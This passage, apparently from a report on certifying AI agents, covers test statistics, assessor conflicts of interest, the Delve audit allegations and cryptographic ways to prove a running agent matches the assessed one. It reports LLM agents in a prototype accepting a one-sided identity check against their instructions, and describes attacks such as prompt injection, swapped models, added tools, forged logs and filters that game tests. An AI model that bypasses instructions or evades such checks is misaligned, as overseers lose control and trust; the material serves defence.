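| Tests passed with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 10,000 conversations |
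|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 33 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be well below the bound, or even zero, but passing all 900 tests is weak evidence of that. An agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations, or ten times a day, would still have a 41% chance of passing them all. If the agent fails one of the 900, the bound rises to about 0.53%, or 53 failures a day.

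Even these figures hold only if every test measures the same thing. KPMG's tests covered several kinds of failure, so a customer worried about one kind should count only the tests for that kind. If 150 of the 900 tests involved prompt injection, finding no failures in those 150 would still be consistent with a 2% failure rate against such attacks.

Tests may also be less independent than they look. Suppose AIUC wrote 90 situations and worded each one ten ways. If the agent treats all ten wordings alike, the 900 tests give no more information than 90 would, and the upper bound is 3.3%.

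Four clean quarterly rounds of 900 would bring the bound down to 0.08%, but only if the agent stayed the same all year. AIUC retests because agents change, and after a change the earlier results are for a different agent. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day holds about 900,000 between quarterly tests. Zeltser advises customers to ask for evidence from the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

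### Why the failure rate in use may be higher

The tests aren't a random sample of the conversations the agent will have, although the formula treats them as one. Schellman says AIUC derives its scenarios from real-world incidents. This makes the tests harder than real use in one way, because most people who contact an energy retailer want to pay a bill and aren't trying to trick the agent. But incidents at other companies may have little in common with the retailer's own difficult cases.

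Suppose 5% of the retailer's conversations come from people settling the account of a relative who has died. If the agent gets a tenth of these wrong, it makes 50 mistakes a day. An assessor whose scenarios never mention a death could run all 900 tests without finding any of these mistakes.

The retailer could fix this for ordinary customers by picking 900 of its past conversations at random, removing the personal details, and having the assessor replay them on a copy of the agent. The 0.33% bound would then apply to the retailer's real customers, at least until they ask about something new.

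Random sampling doesn't measure the risk from attackers, because they choose their requests to make the agent fail. If one attempt in 300 works, a thief who makes 300 different attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The thief can then reuse the successful wording on every account within reach, so the agent's average failure rate no longer describes what will happen. The retailer would learn more from how long skilled testers needed to get an improper refund out of the agent when they were free to change their approach. Even that result soon goes out of date, because attackers invent new methods and can study published incidents as easily as AIUC can.

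Repairs between test runs can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose AIUC's first run finds 18 failures in 900 tests, a rate of 2%. The vendor adds a filter that blocks those 18 requests, AIUC runs the same tests again, and the agent passes them all. A customer who sees only the final result would calculate an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate. But if the filter matches only the wording of those requests, the agent will still fail about 2% of the time on similar requests that weren't in the tests.

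A good repair removes the weakness behind the 18 failures and leaves customers better off. AIUC can find out how good a repair is only by testing the agent on new cases. Neither Schellman nor Fin says whether AIUC does this after repairs, so the retailer should ask, and should also request the number of failures in the first run. A vendor that reports 18 failures and explains convincingly how it fixed them gives the retailer more information than one that reports only a perfect score.

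The tests are still useful because they can expose an agent that falls for well-known tricks, and a vendor can't pass them by writing a better policy. But even Fin, which has a commercial interest in the certificate's reputation, says it doesn't guarantee that an agent will always be secure, safe or reliable.

### Generating tests from an industry's rules

AIUC works from incidents, so it tends to test for things that have already gone wrong somewhere. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes starting instead from the rules that apply to an agent's job and certifying the agent before it goes live.

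In a reported trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule for converting names was dropping the accents from Vietnamese ones. A general set of attacks on AI agents would be unlikely to reveal a fault like that.

The deployer first defines what Tuan and Sanyal call the agent's operational envelope: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply and how independently the agent may act. In one example, a compliance agent may flag suspicious transactions and file reports on them. It may not approve loans, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them.

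Software then generates test scenarios from an ontology, a structured map of the industry's roles, rules and measures. It creates at least two scenarios for each regulation, one where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should notice a violation. Where a rule contains a number, the software adds cases just above and just below it. Other scenarios test business calculations and resistance to attacks. This method lets an assessor count the rules that no scenario tests, which is hard to do with a collection of past incidents.

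An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a senior person's permission to go live, and the system blocks any agent that scores lower. A digital signature ties the certificate to the agent's code, model version and ontology version, and changing any of them invalidates the certificate. This rule is much stricter than AIUC-1's quarterly retests. A vendor that updates its agent every week would need a new certificate every week, which is feasible only if the tests cost little and run automatically.

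The pass mark is less strict. It gives every failure the same weight, so an agent that paid refunds to strangers in 4% of its scenarios could still be approved. The "floors" that Hsu and colleagues proposed for agents in banks would prevent this, because some failures would disqualify an agent whatever its average. A deployer could also run the whole procedure itself, in which case the certificate would be a digitally signed self-declaration.

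To find out whether an ontology leads to better tests, Tuan and Sanyal had an AI model write test scenarios from four kinds of information. The model wrote 15 sets of 30 scenarios from each kind, or 1,800 in total. The scenarios covered financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. The researchers compared them with 125 requirements taken from laws and other regulatory sources. They also planted 25 faults in agents, such as a wrong legal threshold, and checked whether the scenarios exposed them.

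| What the model had to work from | Requirements covered | Planted faults caught when the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| A set of user types and scenario categories | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology gave the best coverage, but only its lead over the method based on user types was statistically significant. Its lead over a model given only the role and the industry could be due to chance. The results didn't support the researchers' prediction that the ontology would also help find more faults, and in the main experiment it found the fewest.

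All four methods produced a suitable test for a fault more often than they caught the fault. With the full ontology, the scenarios included a suitable test for 55% of the faults but exposed only 40% when run. The gap varied between AI models and was reversed with one of them, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a long list of test topics as proof that an assessor would have found a problem under each heading.

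Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, did all the marking in the main experiment, and Tuan and Sanyal left the comparison with human judges to future work. The system that would block unapproved agents is still only a design. Tuan and Sanyal's rules require the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations before anyone issues a certificate, but in the experiment no method averaged more than 59% coverage in any of the five industry groups.

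## Choosing an assessor whose verdict can be believed

The energy retailer has to trust whoever examined the billing agent, but the vendor chose that assessor and pays its fee. Vendors also choose and pay the assessors for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 audits. An assessor that fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient competitor, and the customers who would be harmed by a false pass have no say in who does the assessment.

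Suppose an assessor makes $10,000 a year in profit from the vendor and expects to keep it as a client for five years. Refusing the certificate would cost the assessor $50,000 in lost profit. Passing an agent that should have failed costs it money only if people find out. If the chance of that is 2%, and exposure would cost it $1 million in other business, the expected cost is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000. An assessor that cared only about money would issue the certificate. Most assessors also have professional pride and rules to follow, but a customer can't see how much these count when a large client is unhappy.

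### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer picks its own examiner. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions for the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the existing rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a new system with four changes:

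- Assignment: each plant got an auditor chosen at random.
- Payment: the auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Back-checks: independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- Accuracy bonus: in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

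The researchers also took independent measurements at plants under the old rules. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors.

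The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its rules.

The experiment is the best reason to worry about who picks the assessor, but it doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Gujarat's plants also couldn't opt out, whereas an AI vendor that dislikes one certificate can usually apply for another. And an engineer can check an auditor's pollution reading by measuring the chimney's emissions again. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is for a second assessor to test a copy of the same version with new cases of the same kind. Agents don't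 always give the same answer twice, so small differences would mean little, but a large one would need an explanation, such as if the first assessor reported 2 failures in 900 tests and the second found 40.

### What Delve's customers alleged

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security credentials, and promised to do in days what normally takes months. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve quickly reached a valuation of $300 million and won a place in Y Combinator, a well-known programme for start-ups. Delve's customers still needed an accounting firm to sign their SOC 2 reports, and Delve had a network of auditors.

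In late December 2025, several hundred customers received an anonymous email saying that their confidential audit reports were publicly accessible through a Delve spreadsheet. The sender also alleged that Delve, not the auditors, was writing the reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had made public a document with links to draft reports. He called the other claims false and assured customers that their reports were valid.

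Several customers were not convinced, so they compared notes and published their case under a pseudonym on 18 March 2026. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that audit firms signed them without real checks. The writer's own company bought SOC 2, an ISO 27001 certificate for information security and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000, after Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. The writer admitted that this company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, and stayed silent when Delve's software gave its customers false answers about security.

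The group could check part of its case against the leaked files, which contained 494 SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about security software on employees' devices appeared in 493 of them. Templates are common in the section where that sentence appears, in which a company describes itself, so the overlap is compatible with an honest audit. But readers learn little about any company from a description that fits almost all of them.

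The auditors' own section is harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of months, had identical tests and conclusions, down to a missing word in a sentence about security incidents. Every report stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did would be about one in 700 billion. Even at 99%, it would be only 7%. The reports contain other such coincidences, such as no important change of staff at any of the companies.

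The text therefore almost certainly came from a template and not from tests. Some files already contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its business. It is less clear what the auditors did next. Kaushik described the files as drafts, and an auditor could in principle have tested the controls and corrected the text before signing. DeepDelver alleges that the firms signed reports built on the same template. The auditors' working papers, which should record who tested what and when, would show which account is right.

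### Delve's answer and what followed

According to Sherry's *The Delve scandal*, Delve replied on 20 March that its templates are starting points, that some overlap is to be expected, and that only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports and opinions. Tekieli, in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, points out that Delve's website advertised AI agents that "write reports" and "perform validation of your evidence". Tekieli's company sells whistleblowing software, so it has an interest in the story, but the website's wording is hard to reconcile with Delve's defence.

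The two sides also disagree about how customers found their auditors. DeepDelver alleges that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months went to one of two firms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's response that customers can choose their auditor and that other companies also use the firms in its network. Accorp, one of the two firms, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

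LiteLLM was the best-known customer to leave Delve publicly. It makes a gateway that connects developers' software to AI models, and it had twice used Delve to get certified. In late March, malware that steals passwords and keys got into the open-source version of its product. Digital Today, citing TechCrunch, reported that LiteLLM then ended its relationship with Delve and would get certified again through another company. In LiteLLM's own announcement, *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia doesn't mention Delve but writes that the company will use Vanta, a competing platform, and is separately looking for independent auditors. Nobody has shown that a stricter audit would have kept the malware out, and a company can pass an honest SOC 2 examination and still fall victim to a new attack.

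In early April, Y Combinator dropped Delve, and Delve's founders published a video apologising for the inconvenience and offering customers free re-audits and a new network of auditors. They also said that a "malicious actor" had bought Delve's service under false pretences and taken internal data. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on whether the audits were real.

The dispute reached the courts through a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment platform that used LiteLLM. Compliancehub.wiki lists an amended complaint, dated 5 April, that names Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's parent company as defendants in a federal court in Texas. Tekieli reports that a class action filed in California on 21 April also names Delve. Hausfeld, the law firm that published *Mercor Data Breach*, sued over the breach in California the same day on behalf of people whose recorded interviews and facial data may have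 been exposed. No court appears to have ruled on whether Delve's reports were false, and the claims against it remain allegations.

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, at least one listed company reportedly told investors in its official filings that it was "SOC 2 Type II audited" on the strength of a Delve-based report. In DeepDelver's experience, many large buyers ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send them.

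### Peer review of SOC 2 firms

The accounting profession responded mainly through peer review, in which one firm examines a sample of another's work, normally every three years. According to the AICPA, a "fail" rating means the reviewed firm's quality controls did not give reasonable assurance that its work met professional standards.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance on firms that produce many SOC 2 reports using outside platforms. It warns of firms whose reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients. According to CertPro, which sells compliance services, the main instruction is that reviewers should look at several SOC 2 engagements at a high-volume firm. The AICPA planned to supervise these reviews more closely from 1 June 2026.

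Comparing several reports takes little effort and should work well against copying. A reviewer who reads one templated report may find it sensible, but the problem is obvious to anyone who puts two side by side. The profession could have acted sooner. AICPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* refers to a December 2022 alert to reviewers about the particular risks of SOC work, which came more than three years before DeepDelver's post.

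Peer review also has the conflict of interest it is meant to catch, because accounting firms select their own reviewers. A questions-and-answers guide from the AICPA (2026) advises them on how to choose one and how to find firms that want the work. A reviewer known to be strict may therefore be chosen less often. Another weakness is that reviews happen only every three years, so a firm that relies on templates can sign hundreds of reports between them.

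### AIUC's several jobs

A vendor that wants an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its auditor too, but the larger conflict concerns AIUC itself. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that vendors can get once certified. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, an easier standard or a more forgiving test would attract more vendors, and each new certificate holder is a possible insurance buyer.

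Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies. Companies pay these agencies to rate their bonds, and investors rely on the ratings. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money when a certified agent causes harm. This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond collapsed, so a wrong rating mainly damaged their reputation.

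The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying a weak agent that it expects to cause $300,000 in damage. If it insures the agent and pays for all of the damage, it should expect to lose money by issuing the certificate. But if only one in ten such vendors buys the insurance, AIUC's expected loss per certificate is $30,000, and certifying weak agents is profitable again. AIUC's loss also shrinks if other insurers carry part of the risk, or if the policy excludes the kind of harm the agent is likely to do.

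An insurer can also charge the vendor of a weak agent more instead of turning the agent away. AIUC could protect itself fully by setting a high premium for a risky vendor and still give that vendor the same certificate as everyone else. The retailer would see the certificate but not the premium. To judge the founders' argument, customers would need to know what share of certified agents AIUC insures, up to what amount, and how much of each loss it keeps. With those numbers, they might find that the insurance is a better safeguard than anything the rating agencies had.

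### What the remedies cost

The table shows how different rules change the financial incentive of the assessor that makes $10,000 a year from the billing vendor.

| Arrangement | Cost of failing the client | Expected cost of a false pass | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses and pays; 2% chance of exposure | $50,000 | $20,000 | False pass |
| Vendor must change assessor after three years | $30,000 | $20,000 | False pass |
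| A second assessor's re-checks raise the chance of exposure to 10% | $50,000 | $100,000 | Honest verdict |
| The scheme assigns and pays the assessor | $0 | $20,000 | Honest verdict |
| A platform that sends 50 such clients drops the assessor | $2.5 million | $20,000 | False pass |

The last row describes the situation DeepDelver alleges. An auditor that gets most of its clients through one platform risks losing most of its business if it upsets that platform, even if no single client matters much. Rules that cover only the relationship between auditor and client don't address this dependence.

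Rotation requires the vendor to change assessors every few years, which makes each client less valuable for an assessor to keep. But a new assessor has to learn the vendor's systems, which raises the fee and makes mistakes more likely in the first year. The vendor also picks the successor, so it can replace one lenient assessor with another.

Central assignment has the best evidence behind it, from the Gujarat experiment. But somebody has to run the pool of assessors, set their fees and match them to agents, since a random draw might send a specialist in cloud storage to test an agent that trades shares. Central assignment is also hard to introduce voluntarily. A regulator can make companies accept the assessor they are given, but a private scheme that did so could lose vendors to competitors that let them choose. A scheme that many buyers support has a better chance. AIUC, for instance,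 already accredits its auditors and could draw one at random from those with the right skills.

Re-checking one in ten assessments would raise total costs by about 10% if each repeat costs as much as the original. Vendors would have to keep a copy of the tested version so that the second assessor tests the same agent.

Accreditation makes it harder for incompetent firms to enter the market, and an accreditation body can suspend an assessor that breaks the rules. Assessors pass the expense on to vendors, and it may keep small specialist firms out. Accreditation bodies also charge the assessors they check and see only a small part of each assessor's work, so accreditation probably raises the chance of exposure much less than re-checks do.

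Publishing the assessor's methods lets outsiders judge how demanding the tests were. But vendors could then prepare for those exact tests, so an assessor should publish how it writes and scores its tests and keep the current questions secret.

Disclosing fees costs almost nothing, though vendors and assessors may object that prices are a commercial secret. It would have helped in the Delve case. If DeepDelver's account of the price is right, $6,000 covered SOC 2 work, an ISO certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee went to the penetration test, that comes to $30 an hour. A low fee doesn't prove that an audit was poor, but this one would have made any informed buyer ask questions. The disclosure should include payments and referrals from platforms.

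A customer can get some of this information without waiting for a scheme to change. IANS recommends checking whether the auditor designed its own tests, whether it has a business relationship with the vendor's compliance platform, and how many clients it audits in a year. If a firm's ten auditors complete 500 examinations a year, for example, each examination gets about a week of one person's time, including writing the report.

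### The White House accord

The companies that train the most advanced AI models now face the same choice of assessor. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

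- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and should stop it from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

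The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms similarly. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

According to Mascellino, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and the accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law. If a company hires its auditor before those standards exist, it could favour one willing to apply lenient criteria.

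The accord doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that this is its critical gap because it leaves open who is qualified and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. Her examples are an evaluator that helped design the controls it later reviews, or one that agrees to leave the main risks out of the scope. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and an outside check on the assessors' work.

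Desai runs Schellman, the AIUC-1 auditor, which sells accredited AI assessments, as her article discloses. A rule that only accredited firms may do this work would bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors, including research groups that may know more about testing models than any audit firm. She acknowledges that technical evaluators and auditors have different skills and that AI assessments need both, and she warns that costly requirements could shut out small developers. Her criticism of the accord is valid despite her commercial interest, but all the remedies she lists would leave the developer free to choose and pay its assessor. The results from Gujarat suggest that this arrangement is the most important thing to change.

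The accord applies to model developers, so it places no duty on the retailer's billing vendor. The accord could still help the retailer if the developer of the underlying model shared its auditor's findings with the businesses that build on the model. Currently, the auditor's reports go to the developer's own board.

### The UK's roadmap

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, counted over 524 companies that sell AI assurance in the country. It valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the use of AI. Independent assessors make up only a small part of this market.

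The roadmap identified four obstacles. Buyers can't easily judge the quality of an assessment. Too few people have the necessary mix of technical, legal and auditing skills. Assessors often can't get the information they need from the companies they examine, and methods for testing AI need more research. In response, the ministry proposed bringing together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, map the skills assessors need, and work out good practice on access to information. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

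The ministry considered three ways to guarantee quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It preferred to start with the professionals, because the other two depend on agreed technical standards that mostly don't exist yet. This order is sensible because a person can learn to test for prompt injection, and pass an exam in it, before anyone agrees on how many successful attacks should disqualify an agent from certification.

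Progress since then has been hard for customers to see. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, and there appears to be no UK register of certified AI assessors. A register would help the retailer avoid an assessor that doesn't understand agents, but it would help less with one that understands them well and wants to keep the client. To deal with that conflict of interest, the code of ethics would need strict rules on fees, referrals and advisory work, and a body willing to strike off members who break them.

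## Proving that the running agent is the one that was assessed

Even an assessor with no conflict of interest can vouch only for the version it examined. A SOC 2 report covering January to June may reach the energy retailer in September. By then the vendor may have moved the billing agent to a newer model, rewritten its instructions and given it a tool for issuing store credit. The report would still be accurate for the months it covers, but it would not describe the agent running in September.

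People also mean different things by "the same agent". *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of how computer systems identify agents, separates four kinds of identity. The model is the trained software. The agent is a configured deployment of the model, with standing instructions, tools and access rights. A workload is one running copy on one server, and one configuration can have thousands. A delegated identity is the authority that a person or company has given the agent to act for them. An assessor who tests a billing agent examines the configured deployment, most of which can change while the model stays the same. So a vendor that truthfully says "we still use the same model" has answered only a small part of the retailer's question.

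### Changes that call for a new assessment

Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, proposes that companies publish a signed record of how they govern their AI every month, and issue a new one early after certain changes. These include a new model version or provider, a different list of permitted AI systems, and changes to what the company logs or controls. The proposal is an unfinished draft from one company, Certisyn, and it covers the organisation rather than a single agent. It also doesn't name changes to an agent's standing instructions, which can alter behaviour as much as a new tool can. For the billing agent, a fuller list might look like this:

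| Change | What could go wrong | What the assessor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, model version or provider | The new model falls for tricks that the old one resisted | The technical tests |
| Rewritten standing instructions | "Be generous with unhappy customers" leads to improper refunds | Tests of refunds, privacy and refusals |
| New tool or wider permission | The agent issues store credit, which the refund limit doesn't cover | Tests of the tool, alone and combined with others; the scope statement |
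| Higher refund limit or weaker approval | More money leaves without a human check | Tests of that control |
| Fewer or shorter logs | Nobody can reconstruct a bad payment | The check that the log is complete |
| New countries, customers or data | The agent gets requests that nobody tested | The risk assessment, and tests based on the new requests |
| Serious incident | The certified controls may never have worked | The affected controls, with the certificate suspended in the meantime |

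The vendor and the assessor need to agree in advance which changes are too minor to require retesting, because repeating 900 tests after a spelling correction would be a waste. They should also cap the number of minor changes between assessments, because twenty small edits to the instructions can add up to a different agent. Some changes happen without the vendor's knowledge, for example when a supplier replaces the software behind a tool but keeps the tool's name.

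### How long a fault could last

Suppose someone switches off the €200 approval the day after the assessor leaves, and the agent then pays out €500 a day in improper refunds. The table shows how long this could go on before the next check.

| Type of check | Longest delay | Loss at €500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance that skips this control until recertification | 3 years | €547,500 |
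| Yearly audit | 1 year | €182,500 |
| Quarterly retest, as under AIUC-1 | 3 months | About €46,000 |
| Monthly record | 1 month | About €15,000 |
| Monitor that examines every refund | Minutes, plus the time staff take to respond | Up to €500 if they respond the same day |

If faults begin at random times, the average delay is half the longest delay. But these figures hold only if the next check finds the fault. If a quarterly test has a 50% chance of catching a fault, one in four will survive the first two tests and last more than six months, and one in sixteen will last more than a year.

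Continuous monitoring is the fastest method, but it catches only what someone has set it up to look for, while an auditor can ask questions that nobody thought of beforehand. The vendor also runs the monitor, so the retailer has only the vendor's word that nothing has changed, unless the monitor's reports come with some technical proof.

### How the proofs work

The simplest component is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. An assessor can hash a file that lists the agent's model version, instructions, tools, permissions and refund limit, and print the code in its report. If the same calculation later gives a different code, the file has changed. The code doesn't show what changed or what the instructions were.

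Anyone can copy a hash, so the assessor adds a digital signature made with a secret key and publishes the matching public key. The retailer's software can use the public key to confirm that the assessor signed this text and that nobody has altered it since.

Each entry in a tamper-evident log contains the hash of the previous entry, so if the vendor edits the record of a refund from March, the next entry no longer matches. Such a log can't expose a refund that nobody entered, as Zhao's work on auditable claims showed. In a version described below, both parties to an exchange sign the entry, so neither can later change its account of what the other sent.

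These methods don't stop a vendor from reporting the certified hash while running something else. Remote attestation deals with that by having hardware make the report. (It has nothing to do with an accountant's attestation report.) The software runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) sets out the four basic steps:

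1. The customer's system sends a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The protected hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in memory and signs it together with the challenge.
3. The vendor's server sends the signed result back.
4. The customer's system compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

The random number prevents the vendor from recording a good answer and replaying it later. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that basic attestation shows only which software is installed, not what the machine computes afterwards. A stronger version, called proof of execution, ties the signed statement to a particular program, its input and its output.

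The last component is a verifiable credential, a signed digital certificate that software can check. The *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) from W3C, the main standards body for the web, illustrates the roles with a university degree. The university issues the credential, the graduate holds it, and an employer's system verifies it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) suggests that a regulator or a model auditor could issue an agent's credential. The agent would hold it, and the agent's customer would verify it.

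An assessor also needs a way to cancel a credential. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes W3C's standard method. The issuer, in this case the assessor, publishes a signed list of at least 131,072 ones and zeros. Each credential has a numbered place in the list, and a 1 there means the issuer has revoked the credential. A list of the minimum length takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes when compressed. Because the verifier downloads the whole list, the assessor can't tell which credential the verifier is checking, and so wouldn't learn which companies deal with which vendor.

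The standard distinguishes revocation, which is permanent, from suspension, which the issuer can lift. Suspension would suit an agent under investigation after an incident. A body other than the issuer can publish the list, so a scheme could take the decision to revoke or suspend away from an assessor that doesn't want to lose a client. But if the retailer's system keeps a downloaded list for 24 hours, a revoked agent could still get in for up to a day.

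### One request for access

Together, these components could let the retailer check the billing agent every time it makes a request. For example, the agent might ask to open a customer's account in the retailer's database, which is behind a gateway, a program that controls access.

1. Some weeks earlier, the assessor tested the agent and issued a signed credential. It contains the hash of the configuration, the actions the assessor examined, an expiry date and a place in the revocation list.
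2. The agent requests access, and the gateway replies with a random number.
3. The secure hardware on the vendor's server fingerprints the running software and configuration, then signs the result together with the random number. The server sends this with the credential.
4. The gateway checks the signatures and looks up whether the retailer accepts this assessor and this hardware maker.
5. It compares the fingerprint from the hardware with the one in the credential.
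6. It checks that the credential covers opening accounts, that it hasn't expired and that nobody has revoked it.
7. If everything matches, the gateway gives the agent a key that opens this one account for five minutes.

If the vendor added a store-credit tool last night, step 5 fails and the agent gets nothing. That protects the retailer, but customers can't get their bills explained until the assessor approves the new version. A sensible vendor would get the new credential before switching versions.

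The first step depends on how carefully the assessor checks the agent. *AgentDID* (2026) describes a design for agent credentials in which the issuer checks that the agent runs the stated model and can reach the declared tools before signing. Without this check, the issuer would be certifying the vendor's unverified claims.

The gateway should be ordinary software, not another AI agent. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues built a prototype in which agents from two organisations checked each other's credentials, with language models running the procedure. Success rates varied widely with the model and the software around it. The models sometimes lost data they had already received, or misspelled a field in a credential, which invalidated its signature. In one of several hundred runs, an agent failed to prove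 its identity and the two agents accepted a one-sided check, against their instructions. Such a failure is rare, but an attacker can keep trying until it happens. The team now plans to move the handling of credentials into conventional code.

### Binding an agent to its tools

Existing identity systems are most likely to miss a change when an agent gains a new tool. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) points out that the agent's credentials normally stay valid when this happens. An agent approved to write and test code could add a web browser from a plugin marketplace and still log in everywhere as before.

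Zhou's remedy is a certificate that names the agent's model and includes a hash of its full list of tools, with each tool's version and permissions. Before the agent gets access to anything, software checks, in order, that the chain of signatures leads back to a trusted issuer, that the current tools match the hash, that the request is within the agent's level of trust, and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

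In Zhou's threat model, an attacker can read and alter network traffic, take over some of the agents, create fake ones, secretly add or replace tools, and try to forge log entries. But Zhou assumes that the attacker can't break the cryptography or take over the people and organisations that issue certificates.

Verifying a certificate took 97 microseconds. In a test with five cooperating agents and real calls to a commercial model, all the checks and log entries together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. The system detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, a swapped model and an altered log, and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. OAuth, a common system for granting one program access to another, would have detected none of the attacks. However, Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, so the perfect score shows that the software works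 as designed, but other attacks might still succeed.

One of the seven attacks passed the certificate check because the agent had a valid certificate but secretly returned text supplied by the attacker. Zhou detected it by replay, running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the answers. Replay works well only with models that answer the same prompt consistently. When Zhou gave models the same prompts several times, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers agreed with one another on 98.7% of characters on average, and Kimi K2.5's on only 16.9%. Answers from different models agreed on 11.4%. With a model as variable as Kimi K2.5, a customer could hardly tell whether an answer came from the declared model or a substitute.

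Several kinds of change and attack remain outside the scheme:

- For a closed-source tool, the hash covers the name, version and description of the interface. The supplier can replace the code behind them without affecting the hash.
- A hidden instruction in a customer's message changes no tools, so the agent still passes. The log can help investigators trace the attack afterwards, but the scheme doesn't block it.
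- If one of the tools can run any program, the certificate records that fact truthfully and puts no limit on what the programs do.
- The certificate has no field for standing instructions, so a vendor could tell the agent to be more generous with refunds and keep the same certificate.

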